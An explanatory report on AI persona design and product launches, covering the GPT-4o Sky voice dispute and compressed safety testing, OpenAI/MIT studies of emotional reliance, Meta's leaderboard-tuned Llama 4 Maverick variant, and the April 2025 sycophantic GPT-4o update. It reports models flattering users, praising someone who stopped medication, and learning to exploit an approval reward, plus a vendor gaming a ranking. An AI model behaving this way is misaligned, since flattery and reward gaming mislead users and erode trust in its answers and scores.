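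OpenAI denied imitating Johansson's voice and described its casting process in *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). By that account, the company worked with casting directors in early 2023 to set criteria, including "an approachable voice that inspires trust." On 10 May 2023 they issued a call for actors and received over 400 submissions in under a week. The casting team narrowed these to 14, OpenAI chose five, and the actors recorded in San Francisco in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson on 11 September about becoming a sixth voice. She declined a week later, and the five voices went live on 25 September.

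The company also confirmed that Altman had contacted Johansson's team again on 10 May 2024, three days before the demo, to ask whether she might reconsider. It paused Sky on 19 May "out of respect for her concerns." Altman apologised for not communicating better.

The Washington Post's investigation supports OpenAI's account of the casting. OpenAI had supplied the documents, but the paper also interviewed people involved in the process, including the actor's agent, and listened to brief recordings of the actor's first voice test, in which her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. The agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her client. Jang said that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, alone decided on the voices and that Altman was abroad for much of the casting.

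OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have hired an imitator in response to Johansson's refusal. The casting records do not show why Altman approached her again just before the launch, or why he then posted the film's title. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that OpenAI would have to explain both if the matter reached a jury. He said the jury would probably have to decide whether people could identify Sky's voice as Johansson's. In the 1980s the singer Bette Midler won a case against Ford, which had hired an impersonator for an advertisement after she refused to sing in it. Sky's actor, by contrast, was using her own voice.

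The timing also suggests that people were reacting to the voice's delivery and to Altman's post, since the same actor's voice had been in ChatGPT for more than seven months without attracting much attention. In the demo it laughed, teased and took audible breaths, and the post alluded to the film *Her*. Much of the resemblance probably lay in the manner of speaking, which the casting records do not cover.

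The episode is mixed evidence that demos put pressure on design. A year before the demo, the casting directors were already looking for a "warm, engaging, confidence-inspiring, charismatic voice" for an ordinary product, so the demo did not create the warmth. OpenAI also had months of user reactions to the five voices and may have chosen Sky for the demo because people liked it. Everyday use explains the new delivery less easily, because the public had not yet had access to it.

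The film *Her* may have influenced the voice. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint filed in June 2026 by the mother of a ChatGPT user who died by suicide, quotes Altman as saying in September 2023 that the film had "more than a little bit inspired" OpenAI. He was speaking generally and did not say that anyone had designed this voice to match the film or to please a launch audience.

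### The voice that users received

GPT-4o's text and image features began reaching paying customers on the day of the demo. OpenAI promised subscribers the new voice mode "in the coming weeks", but that summer it delayed the release until autumn because safety tests were still under way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The announcement had led many users to expect the new voice mode immediately. For months after the demo, ChatGPT users could talk only to the older, slower voice mode.

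OpenAI eventually released the feature as Advanced Voice Mode, without the Sky voice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside testers who used it before the release said "thank you" to it more often than to the text version, and that some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides the best dated evidence of how the released voice behaved. The researchers ran automated classifiers on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Each classifier was a language model used to detect one thing, such as the assistant calling the user "honey" or "sweetie". Most were triggered three to ten times as often in spoken conversations as in written ones. Yet the new voice triggered them slightly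 less often than the old three-program version, which had drawn no comparable complaints about flirting.

The released voice's wording does not seem to have been unusually affectionate. Phang and colleagues suggest that people may not yet have got used to talking to the voice. The classifiers also worked from transcripts, which leave out the tone that made the demo flirtatious.

In an experiment that autumn, the same researchers used one system prompt to make the voice more engaging than the default and another to make it more distant and professional. The demo persona and the released one could therefore have been the same model under different instructions. Finding out whether OpenAI toned the voice down would require the instructions used on stage and recordings of both versions answering the same questions. The company later made the voice more expressive in its June 2025 upgrade.

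### One week of tests

The delay gave OpenAI several more months to test the voice, but the text model got no extra time. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush through a new set of catastrophic-risk tests in about a week to meet a May launch date that the company's leaders had chosen. One said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and an insider complained that the company had planned it "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch."

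OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process," but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the team responsible for the tests, unnamed in The Decoder's summary, said the team had completed them all on a compressed timeline. The representative called this "just not the best way to do it" and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

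The critics and the company largely agree on what happened. Both describe a hurried process, and nobody in these accounts names a test that OpenAI dropped. They disagree about whether a week was long enough to test properly. The party is embarrassing but weak evidence, since companies have to book venues and could still call off a launch. It does suggest that the leadership did not expect the tests to change the date.

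Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under control, resigned that week and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He said he had disagreed with leadership about priorities "for quite some time", so GPT-4o can't have been his only reason.

Several families have alleged in court that Altman brought the GPT-4o launch forward to beat Google. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, made this allegation in August 2025. Their complaint says that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to probe the model for dangerous behaviour (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). It also says that the new deadline "made proper safety testing impossible," in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’*.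 A suit over the death of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey alleges an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing," Fortune (2025) reported. More suits followed, including eight from state attorneys general (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

The Carrier complaint, which gives the most detailed version, alleges that OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4o for later in 2024, that Altman learned in the spring of Google's plans for 14 May, and that he then ordered a launch on 13 May "to steal the spotlight." It contrasts GPT-4o's one week of testing with the more than six months for GPT-4, the previous model.

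The dates fit the complaint's account, but they would also fit a launch that OpenAI had long planned for the same week as its rival's event. The complaint's footnotes cite no document for the original schedule or for Altman's order. Some of its supporting quotations may not be about GPT-4o. It quotes a tester who called the reduced testing time "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster", but the quotes come from a Financial Times article published in April 2025, 11 months after the launch.

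OpenAI answered the Raine complaint in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy, denied that ChatGPT had caused it and said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI defended the launch by saying GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

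That reply concerns the quality of the tests and doesn't say who chose 13 May or why. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025), the family's lawyer complained that OpenAI had not addressed the claim of a rushed launch. OpenAI's public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), doesn't mention the date either. It says that the complaint quoted Raine's chats selectively and that OpenAI had given the court the full transcripts under seal.

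### Whether more time would have caught the persona

Catastrophic-risk tests are meant to measure whether a model could contribute to a disaster, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. They do not measure flattery or dependence, so six months of them would probably have revealed little more about GPT-4o's persona than one week did.

The mental health testing that OpenAI cites in court is more relevant. Such a test might check whether the model gives a crisis line's number to someone who mentions suicide. A model can do that reliably and still become the person's only confidant over several months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had not studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until the new voice prompted it to. If so, the company had no established test of attachment to cut short in May 2024. In a related criticism, the Raine complaint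 cites a later system card to argue that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, although the company had designed it for long conversations.

More time might still have helped if OpenAI had spent it on people talking to the model. The testers who told the voice they would miss it had used it long enough to feel attached, without following a script for measuring attachment.

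The Carrier complaint's chronology also weakens the link between the launch and the harm it describes. Alice Carrier, who was 24 when she died in July 2025, first mentioned suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in March 2024, before GPT-4o existed. According to the complaint, the chatbot "continued to reply appropriately" throughout 2024, including GPT-4o's first seven months, and changed for the worse after later updates. One was the flattering text update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Longer testing in May 2024 would have covered a model that, even on the plaintiff's account, was still answering Carrier appropriately.

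OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, three months after the text model's launch but before most subscribers had the new voice. In it, the company warned about emotional reliance, a risk it had not yet measured: "Users might form social relationships with the AI, reducing their need for human interaction," as quoted by PolitiFact.

### The studies with MIT

In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and MIT began to measure how ChatGPT's voice mode affected users. They surveyed people who already used it and ran a controlled trial with recruits, then published the results in the spring of 2025.

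The survey drew 4,076 responses in mid-November 2024. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users," who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. The rest came from a random sample of its users. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them, but only a minority in either group did consider it a friend. The sample may not be typical, because people chose whether to respond and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although Advanced Voice Mode had at first been available only on phones.

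The researchers also ran their classifiers on the spoken conversations of about 6,000 power users. On most measures, the majority almost never showed signs of emotional involvement. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

Because a survey can't show whether the voice creates attachment or attracts people who are inclined to it, the trial assigned participants to groups at random. The team asked 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. One third had text only, one third had a voice with an emotionally distant manner, and one third had a more engaging voice. Within each group, some participants were given personal topics to discuss, some were given practical ones, and the rest could talk about anything. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional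 dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that a person has trouble controlling.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries summarise the outcome by saying that voice mode made no difference and that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst results. The claim about heavy users is consistent with the papers, but the claim about voice mode is consistent with only some versions of them.

Phang and colleagues report that both voices were associated with less loneliness, less dependence and less problematic use than text, after controlling for how long people had used the chatbot. The advantage shrank with heavy use. People who spent a long time with the distant voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than comparable text users. The MIT team's fuller account of the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025),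 initially reported similar results. The abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), instead states: "No significant effects were detected from experimental conditions." The Times's wording matches the revision.

The revised conclusion is the safer one, because controlling for usage time can mislead. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of ChatGPT, but the participants chose how much to use it. Suppose an engaging voice leads people to talk for ten minutes a day instead of five, and the extra minutes make them lonelier. Comparing the groups as assigned would include that harm, but comparing people who talked for equally long would remove it, and the voice could look harmless or even beneficial.

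In the month-long trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and socialised less, and the heaviest users also became more dependent on it. This does not show that heavy use was harmful, since they may have used it more because they were already having a bad month. Participants as a whole became less lonely but also socialised less. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

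These findings weaken the simplest worry about the demo, that a warm voice would by itself make ordinary users lonely or dependent. The researchers detected no such effect over four weeks. But most participants used the assistant for little more than the required five minutes a day, and none of them heard Sky, because the study used two other voices, Ember and Sol. The engaging version may also have been tamer than the one on stage.

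A concern about a small number of vulnerable people is harder to dismiss. The engaging voice with no set topic, the condition most like the demo, was the most common condition among the tenth of participants who used the assistant most. But that group had only about 98 people across nine conditions, or about 11 in each if voice and topic made no difference, so a few talkative people could have put it first. The result is a reason to run a larger and longer trial that tests whether a charming persona leads some people to use an assistant far more.

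When the trial assigned people at random to text or voice, the assistant's replies showed more signs of affection in text than in either voice, including the engaging one. Among ordinary users, spoken conversations had contained far more emotional content than written ones, so part of that gap may come from who chooses to talk aloud and what they talk about. The trial's result may also reflect longer written replies, which would give the classifiers more to find. Even so, it weakens the case that the voice was the main problem, because ChatGPT's written persona was already at least as affectionate in its wording as the voice that had caused the controversy.

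## Llama 4 and the version built for a leaderboard, April 2025

In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score that a different version had earned on a preference leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators then published that version's answers to more than 2,000 prompts, and anyone could download the released model and give it the same prompts. Outsiders could therefore compare the two versions' answers, which they cannot do for the voice OpenAI showed in May 2024 and the one subscribers later received.

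### How votes become a rating

The leaderboard was Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023 and later became LMArena and then Arena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), visitors can continue the conversation with two anonymous models before voting for one of them, a tie or "both are bad", and they learn the models' names only after voting.

The site could rank models by how often they win, but a model that had mostly met weak opponents would then look strong. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), who audited the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that it uses the Bradley-Terry model instead. This statistical method gives each model one number for its strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two models' numbers. A computer then finds the set of numbers that best fits all the votes. If *d* is one model's rating minus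 its opponent's, its expected win rate is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so the stronger model should win about 64% of the time. A lead of 20 points gives only 53%. Models near the top are often that close, so a model can climb several places without most users noticing the difference. The votes also don't record why people preferred an answer, so a vote for a charming answer counts as much as a vote for a correct one.

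### Two Mavericks

Meta released Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, on 5 April 2025. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That put it in second place on the leaderboard, above GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). In the fine print, Meta described this version as "optimized for conversationality."

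People who tried the released model soon noticed that it behaved differently from the leaderboard version. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), Nathan Lambert called the leaderboard version's character "juvenile" and said the released model had "a reasonable tone." The leaderboard version's published answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

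Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Feedback Forensics* by giving the released model the prompts that the leaderboard version had answered. An AI judge then decided which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. The score, which runs from −1 to 1, is in effect the share of pairs in which the judge picked the leaderboard version minus the share in which it picked the released one.

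| Trait | Score for the leaderboard version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| Compliments the user more | 0.92 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

The operators also added the released model to the site, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd. The Decoder cautioned that the gaps between models were often marginal and that some older systems ranked above widely used Claude models. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how useful Maverick was, but it shows how much the advertised rank depended on the special version.

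This is unusually clear evidence that a showcased model can behave differently from the released one. Visitors to the site wrote the prompts, both versions answered the same ones, and Meta acknowledged that the versions differed. With Google's 2023 Gemini video, viewers had to allow for editing, hidden prompts and uncertainty about which model they were watching. A cheerful system prompt could have produced some of the difference between the Llama 4 versions, since Findeis and colleagues ran the released model themselves and did not control how Meta had set up the other one. Even if it did, voters still saw a livelier assistant than the one people could download.

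The comparison covers only the downloadable model. Meta also invited people to try its Llama 4 assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, but did not specify in its launch post which version's persona the assistant had.

The comparison also doesn't show a difference in safety. Findeis and colleagues found almost no gap between the versions in harmful content (−0.02), refusals (−0.02) or suggestions of illegal acts (0.00). A score near zero can mean that the two versions behaved alike, or that the judge rarely found the trait in either answer, which is likely if most of the prompts were harmless. Meta described its safety tests in the launch post, including simulated attackers who persist over several turns, but did not say which version it had tested. To compare their safety, someone would have to give both versions the same dangerous requests and the same long conversations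 with users in distress, and outsiders no longer have access to the experimental one. The experimental version's compliments are not proof of sycophancy, because a model can praise a question and still correct the false belief behind it.

### What Meta and the operators said

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a "chat optimized version" that "also performs well on LMArena." Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. He blamed the uneven quality people were seeing on outside services that had not yet set the models up properly.

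Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was more candid in a podcast interview that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on 1 May. He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top," and that the released version had "no tuning for that at all." He argued that such rankings often reflect uses unlike those of ordinary people, and that Meta preferred to go by what users of its own products value.

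This is close to an admission that marketing shaped the design, since Meta tuned a persona for voters and advertised the result at launch. But if Zuckerberg's account is right, only the version shown to voters had the enthusiastic persona. Developers got a plainer one, so launch marketing misled people about the downloadable model without changing its default persona. Willison, who had been impressed by the second-place ranking, told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me" because he could not use the model that had earned it.

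There is less evidence of schedule pressure, and none of it shows that Meta dropped a test. Lambert found a code change suggesting that Meta had brought the launch forward from Monday 7 April. The Verge cited a report in The Information that Meta had repeatedly delayed the release because the model fell short of internal expectations. When asked why Meta had launched on a Saturday, Zuckerberg replied, "That's when it was ready."

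The operators published their 2,000 contests on 8 April, with a statement that Willison reproduced. They said that Meta had not read their policy the way they expected companies to, and that it should have been more open about customising the model to suit human preferences. According to The Verge, Meta had not explicitly broken a rule. The operators promised to rewrite their policies.

### Private tests and lucky winners

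Three weeks after the Llama 4 launch, Singh and colleagues published a broader criticism of the site. They combined data on 2 million contests between models, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and they disclosed this. By collecting contests from the site in early 2025, they identified 27 anonymous Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google had ten anonymous models on the main leaderboard. A company could test many variants in private and publish a score only for the one it released.

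Choosing the best of many scores can inflate a rating by luck alone. Suppose a company enters 27 variants, each with a true rating of 1300, and the limited number of votes gives each measured rating a random error with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Any one variant has only about a 2% chance of scoring 1320 or more, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is about 46%, and the best of them will score about 1320 on average. If the company publishes only that score, the model will look about 20 points better than it is. New votes would then tend to pull its rating back towards 1300.

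Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to the real site. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The researchers also simulated testing many variants, but their paper gives inconsistent gains, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

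LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's result depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. By their calculation, a company that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and the gain would disappear as new votes came in. They added that any provider could test variants privately, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025.

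The operators have the better argument about luck. Each identical copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. An 11-point bonus would raise the expected win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to just under 52%, which seems too little to explain most of the difference between second place and 32nd.

The criticism is stronger when the variants differ. LMArena maintained that any large gain "has to come from substantial model improvements," and that helping companies find their best models is a good thing. But a preference leaderboard counts anything that wins more votes as an improvement. If one of 27 variants is more enthusiastic than the rest and voters enjoy it, its lead will hold as new votes come in, and the process will select for enthusiasm. It is unknown whether this happened at Meta, because the company has not published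 how its 27 variants differed or what they scored.

Companies can also learn from the site's data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from nothing to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The operators objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. (Using people's ratings directly as a training reward, as OpenAI did that spring, is a more direct way to build their taste into a model.)

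### Correcting for style

The site's operators already knew that presentation won votes. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, asked in *Does style matter?* why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and introduced a correction called style control.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain how style control works in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The ordinary calculation attributes every win to the strength of the winning model. Style control also considers how the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists. It estimates how much each difference helps an answer win, whichever model wrote it, and removes that effect from the models' ratings. It measures the difference in length relative to the length of the answers, so 20 extra words matter a lot between two very short answers and hardly at all between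 two long ones. Length had the largest effect. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

The experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth under style control, according to The Decoder. The drop is modest for a model with such distinctive formatting, which suggests voters also liked something that style control did not adjust for.

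Maverick's tone may have helped it win. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues published *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which used an AI model to grade each answer's emotional tone on a five-level scale and added tone and emoji to the ranking calculation. The experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking again. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same win rate as a 100-point lead. The number of emoji made almost no difference once the calculation took tone and length into account, so Maverick's emoji were probably a by-product of its enthusiasm rather than the reason it won.

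Even the extended version of style control has no separate term for compliments, for agreeing with the user or for sounding more certain than the facts allow. In 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024, Findeis and colleagues found that voters tended to prefer the more confident answer and to reject the one that admitted more uncertainty. These tendencies were weak, and voters also favoured factual correctness, but style control would not remove either tendency.

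The correction may also remove too much. Li and colleagues point out that an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the calculation can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a similar French site called Compar:IA, found that correcting for formatting made the ranking agree less with seven tests of ability. A style-controlled ranking is therefore useful alongside the uncorrected one, but it isn't a pure measure of a model's ability.

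### Rankings as part of a launch in 2026

Leading models still join the leaderboard soon after their release, if not before. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 were added to the text ranking in September 2026. Arena still lets companies test several anonymous variants first. It also lets them offer a finished model on the site before its general release, with its score shown immediately, if they publicly promise to release it within two weeks. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any anonymously tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version.

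Arena's rules now address what Meta did. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that uses this early-release route must confirm in writing that the model on the site is identical to the one it plans to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. The April 2026 rules also let a company choose the system prompt for its public entry, so the same model could have had a different manner on the site than in the company's app. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer mentions that option.

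Arena has also begun to rank models on things other than preference. In June 2026 it introduced a leaderboard for longer tasks, based on signals such as how often users correct the model. In October it added an "Alignment Index", which counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a job, but neither ranking measures tone.

Old leaderboard scores can still be cited after they have been corrected. *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models*, an April 2026 note from the bank MUFG, listed the top models of previous years using Arena's data. It ranked "Llama 4 Maverick Experimental," the version that Meta had not released for download, second for April 2025.

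The requirement that the ranked and released models be identical protects buyers from a repeat of the Maverick case, but it also changes companies' incentives. Meta could win votes with one persona and release another. A company that follows the new rule must either enter its ordinary persona and accept its rank, or give all its users the persona that voters liked.

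## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

Less than three weeks after Meta released Llama 4, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with a new persona that had done well in a small trial. Users immediately complained about its flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within five days. The public knows more about this release than about most because OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries later interviewed employees for the New York Times. Some of those employees spoke anonymously, and their account differs from the company's on one important point.

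### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it on Friday. Altman wrote on X, "we updated GPT-4o today! improved both intelligence and personality," as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). In its release notes, OpenAI described better handling of saved memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made the model "more proactive." By Saturday Altman had admitted that the model "glazes too much," slang for heaping on praise, and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

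Over the weekend, users posted examples. One told ChatGPT that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet," and it answered, "That's incredibly powerful" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). Another said they had stopped their medication and gone through a spiritual awakening, and it replied, "I am so proud of you" (CNN, 2025). A third proposed a business selling literal "shit on a stick," and it called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "genius" (Willison, *7 posts tagged "sycophancy"*).

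These screenshots do not reliably show how often ChatGPT behaved this way, since people share the most extreme answers and some were trying to provoke silly ones. But the flattery also appeared in ordinary work. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking for feedback on an outline and being told her material was "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer." OpenAI wrote that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions."

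By Sunday 27 April the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt first, late that night, because that was faster than changing the model. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows the old and new instructions, which a user had extracted. The company had replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

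Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found a fix, which suggested that the prompt was the cause. OpenAI later confirmed that the prompt's line about the user's vibe was not to blame, and other observers pointed out that the line had been there for much longer. The new prompt was a stopgap for a fault in the model itself.

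OpenAI started the full rollback on Monday 28 April and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. On Tuesday, Altman said it was complete for free users and would reach paying users "hopefully later today."

### How separate changes could add up to flattery

OpenAI gave its first explanation that same day in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Three days later it gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy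 in check." It called this an early assessment and published no weights or scores.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, and training scores each possible answer in two ways. The main reward measures whether the answer is accurate and useful, and the approval reward measures how much the user is likely to like it. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on approval. A flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval carries a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are:

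Candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

Flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The two are equal when 0.7*w* = 0.3, so flattery wins once *w*, the weight on approval, exceeds about 0.43, or 43%. Suppose approval starts at 30% of the weight, and engineers are considering three changes that each happen to raise it by six percentage points.

| Changes included | Weight of approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
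|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.710 | 0.620 |
| Any one | 36% | 0.692 | 0.644 |
| Any two | 42% | 0.674 | 0.668 |
| All three | 48% | 0.656 | 0.692 |

Engineers who tested each of the three changes separately would see the candid answer still score higher than the flattering one. When all three are combined, training starts to favour flattery across a huge number of prompts.

Real training is more complicated than this. Fresher data, for instance, does not literally raise the weight of approval. The balance also depends on the question. If a user gets a sum wrong and the model agrees, the answer might score zero on the main reward, and approval would then need a much larger weight for agreeing to score higher than correcting the user. A model could therefore start flattering people who ask for advice while its math results hold steady or even improve, which fits the "intelligence" half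 of Altman's announcement.

Thumbs data also has weaknesses. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs ratings and that this model was too easy to exploit, so ChatGPT learned to get high scores without giving better answers. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. For example, a user who has described their business plan is unlikely to judge the reply neutrally.

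OpenAI's two statements leave it unclear how new the use of such feedback was. In the first, OpenAI listed thumbs data among the things it uses to teach its models, as if this were routine, but in the second it presented the thumbs reward as an addition made in this update. A Wall Street Journal story by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, suggests that OpenAI had already used a related signal. According to extracts published by ziyunli, people involved in the training said that GPT-4o had learned from users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT displayed side by side millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization." Some warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates. If this account is right,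 the April update added a second measure of user approval to a model that had already learned from the first.

OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### The decision to release

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

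None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as mirroring users and emotional reliance, but did not include their work in its pre-release checks. This is hard to excuse, because OpenAI had already warned against sycophancy in its Model Spec. Nolan quotes the spec's instruction that an assistant asked to critique someone's work should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise." Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

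Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company "hadn't run the right tests." He also asked what a sycophancy test would have revealed. A test would only have produced a score, and someone would still have had to decide how much flattery was too much. OpenAI might have given a middling score less weight than an excellent A/B result, as it did with its testers' concerns.

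Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many slightly different versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from the version that became the update, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. OpenAI did not mention HH's return rate in either of its accounts.

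HH still had to go through the vibe check, run by the Model Behavior team. The team was responsible for ChatGPT's tone and over the years had helped turn it from what the Times calls "a prudent robot" into a warm friend. A team member told the newspaper that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

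OpenAI gave a milder account, writing that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The two accounts may overlap, since a tester could have written "tone" in a report and "sycophancy" in a chat with colleagues, and OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while." But if the employees are right, the company overruled specialists who had correctly identified the fault, and not just testers who felt a vague unease.

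Lambert is fairly sympathetic. He estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and he notes that new models often seem odd in ways nobody can identify. Researchers also build their careers on improving measurable scores, so they tend to trust a number over a gut feeling. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, is much harsher and describes the process as close to "a five alarm fire," since sycophancy was one of the most likely faults and was not hard to test for.

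The harsher view seems right about the missing test. Whether it was reckless to overrule the testers depends partly on how often their doubts have proved correct, which OpenAI has not published. If they object to most new versions and users usually end up happy, a manager could reasonably discount one more objection.

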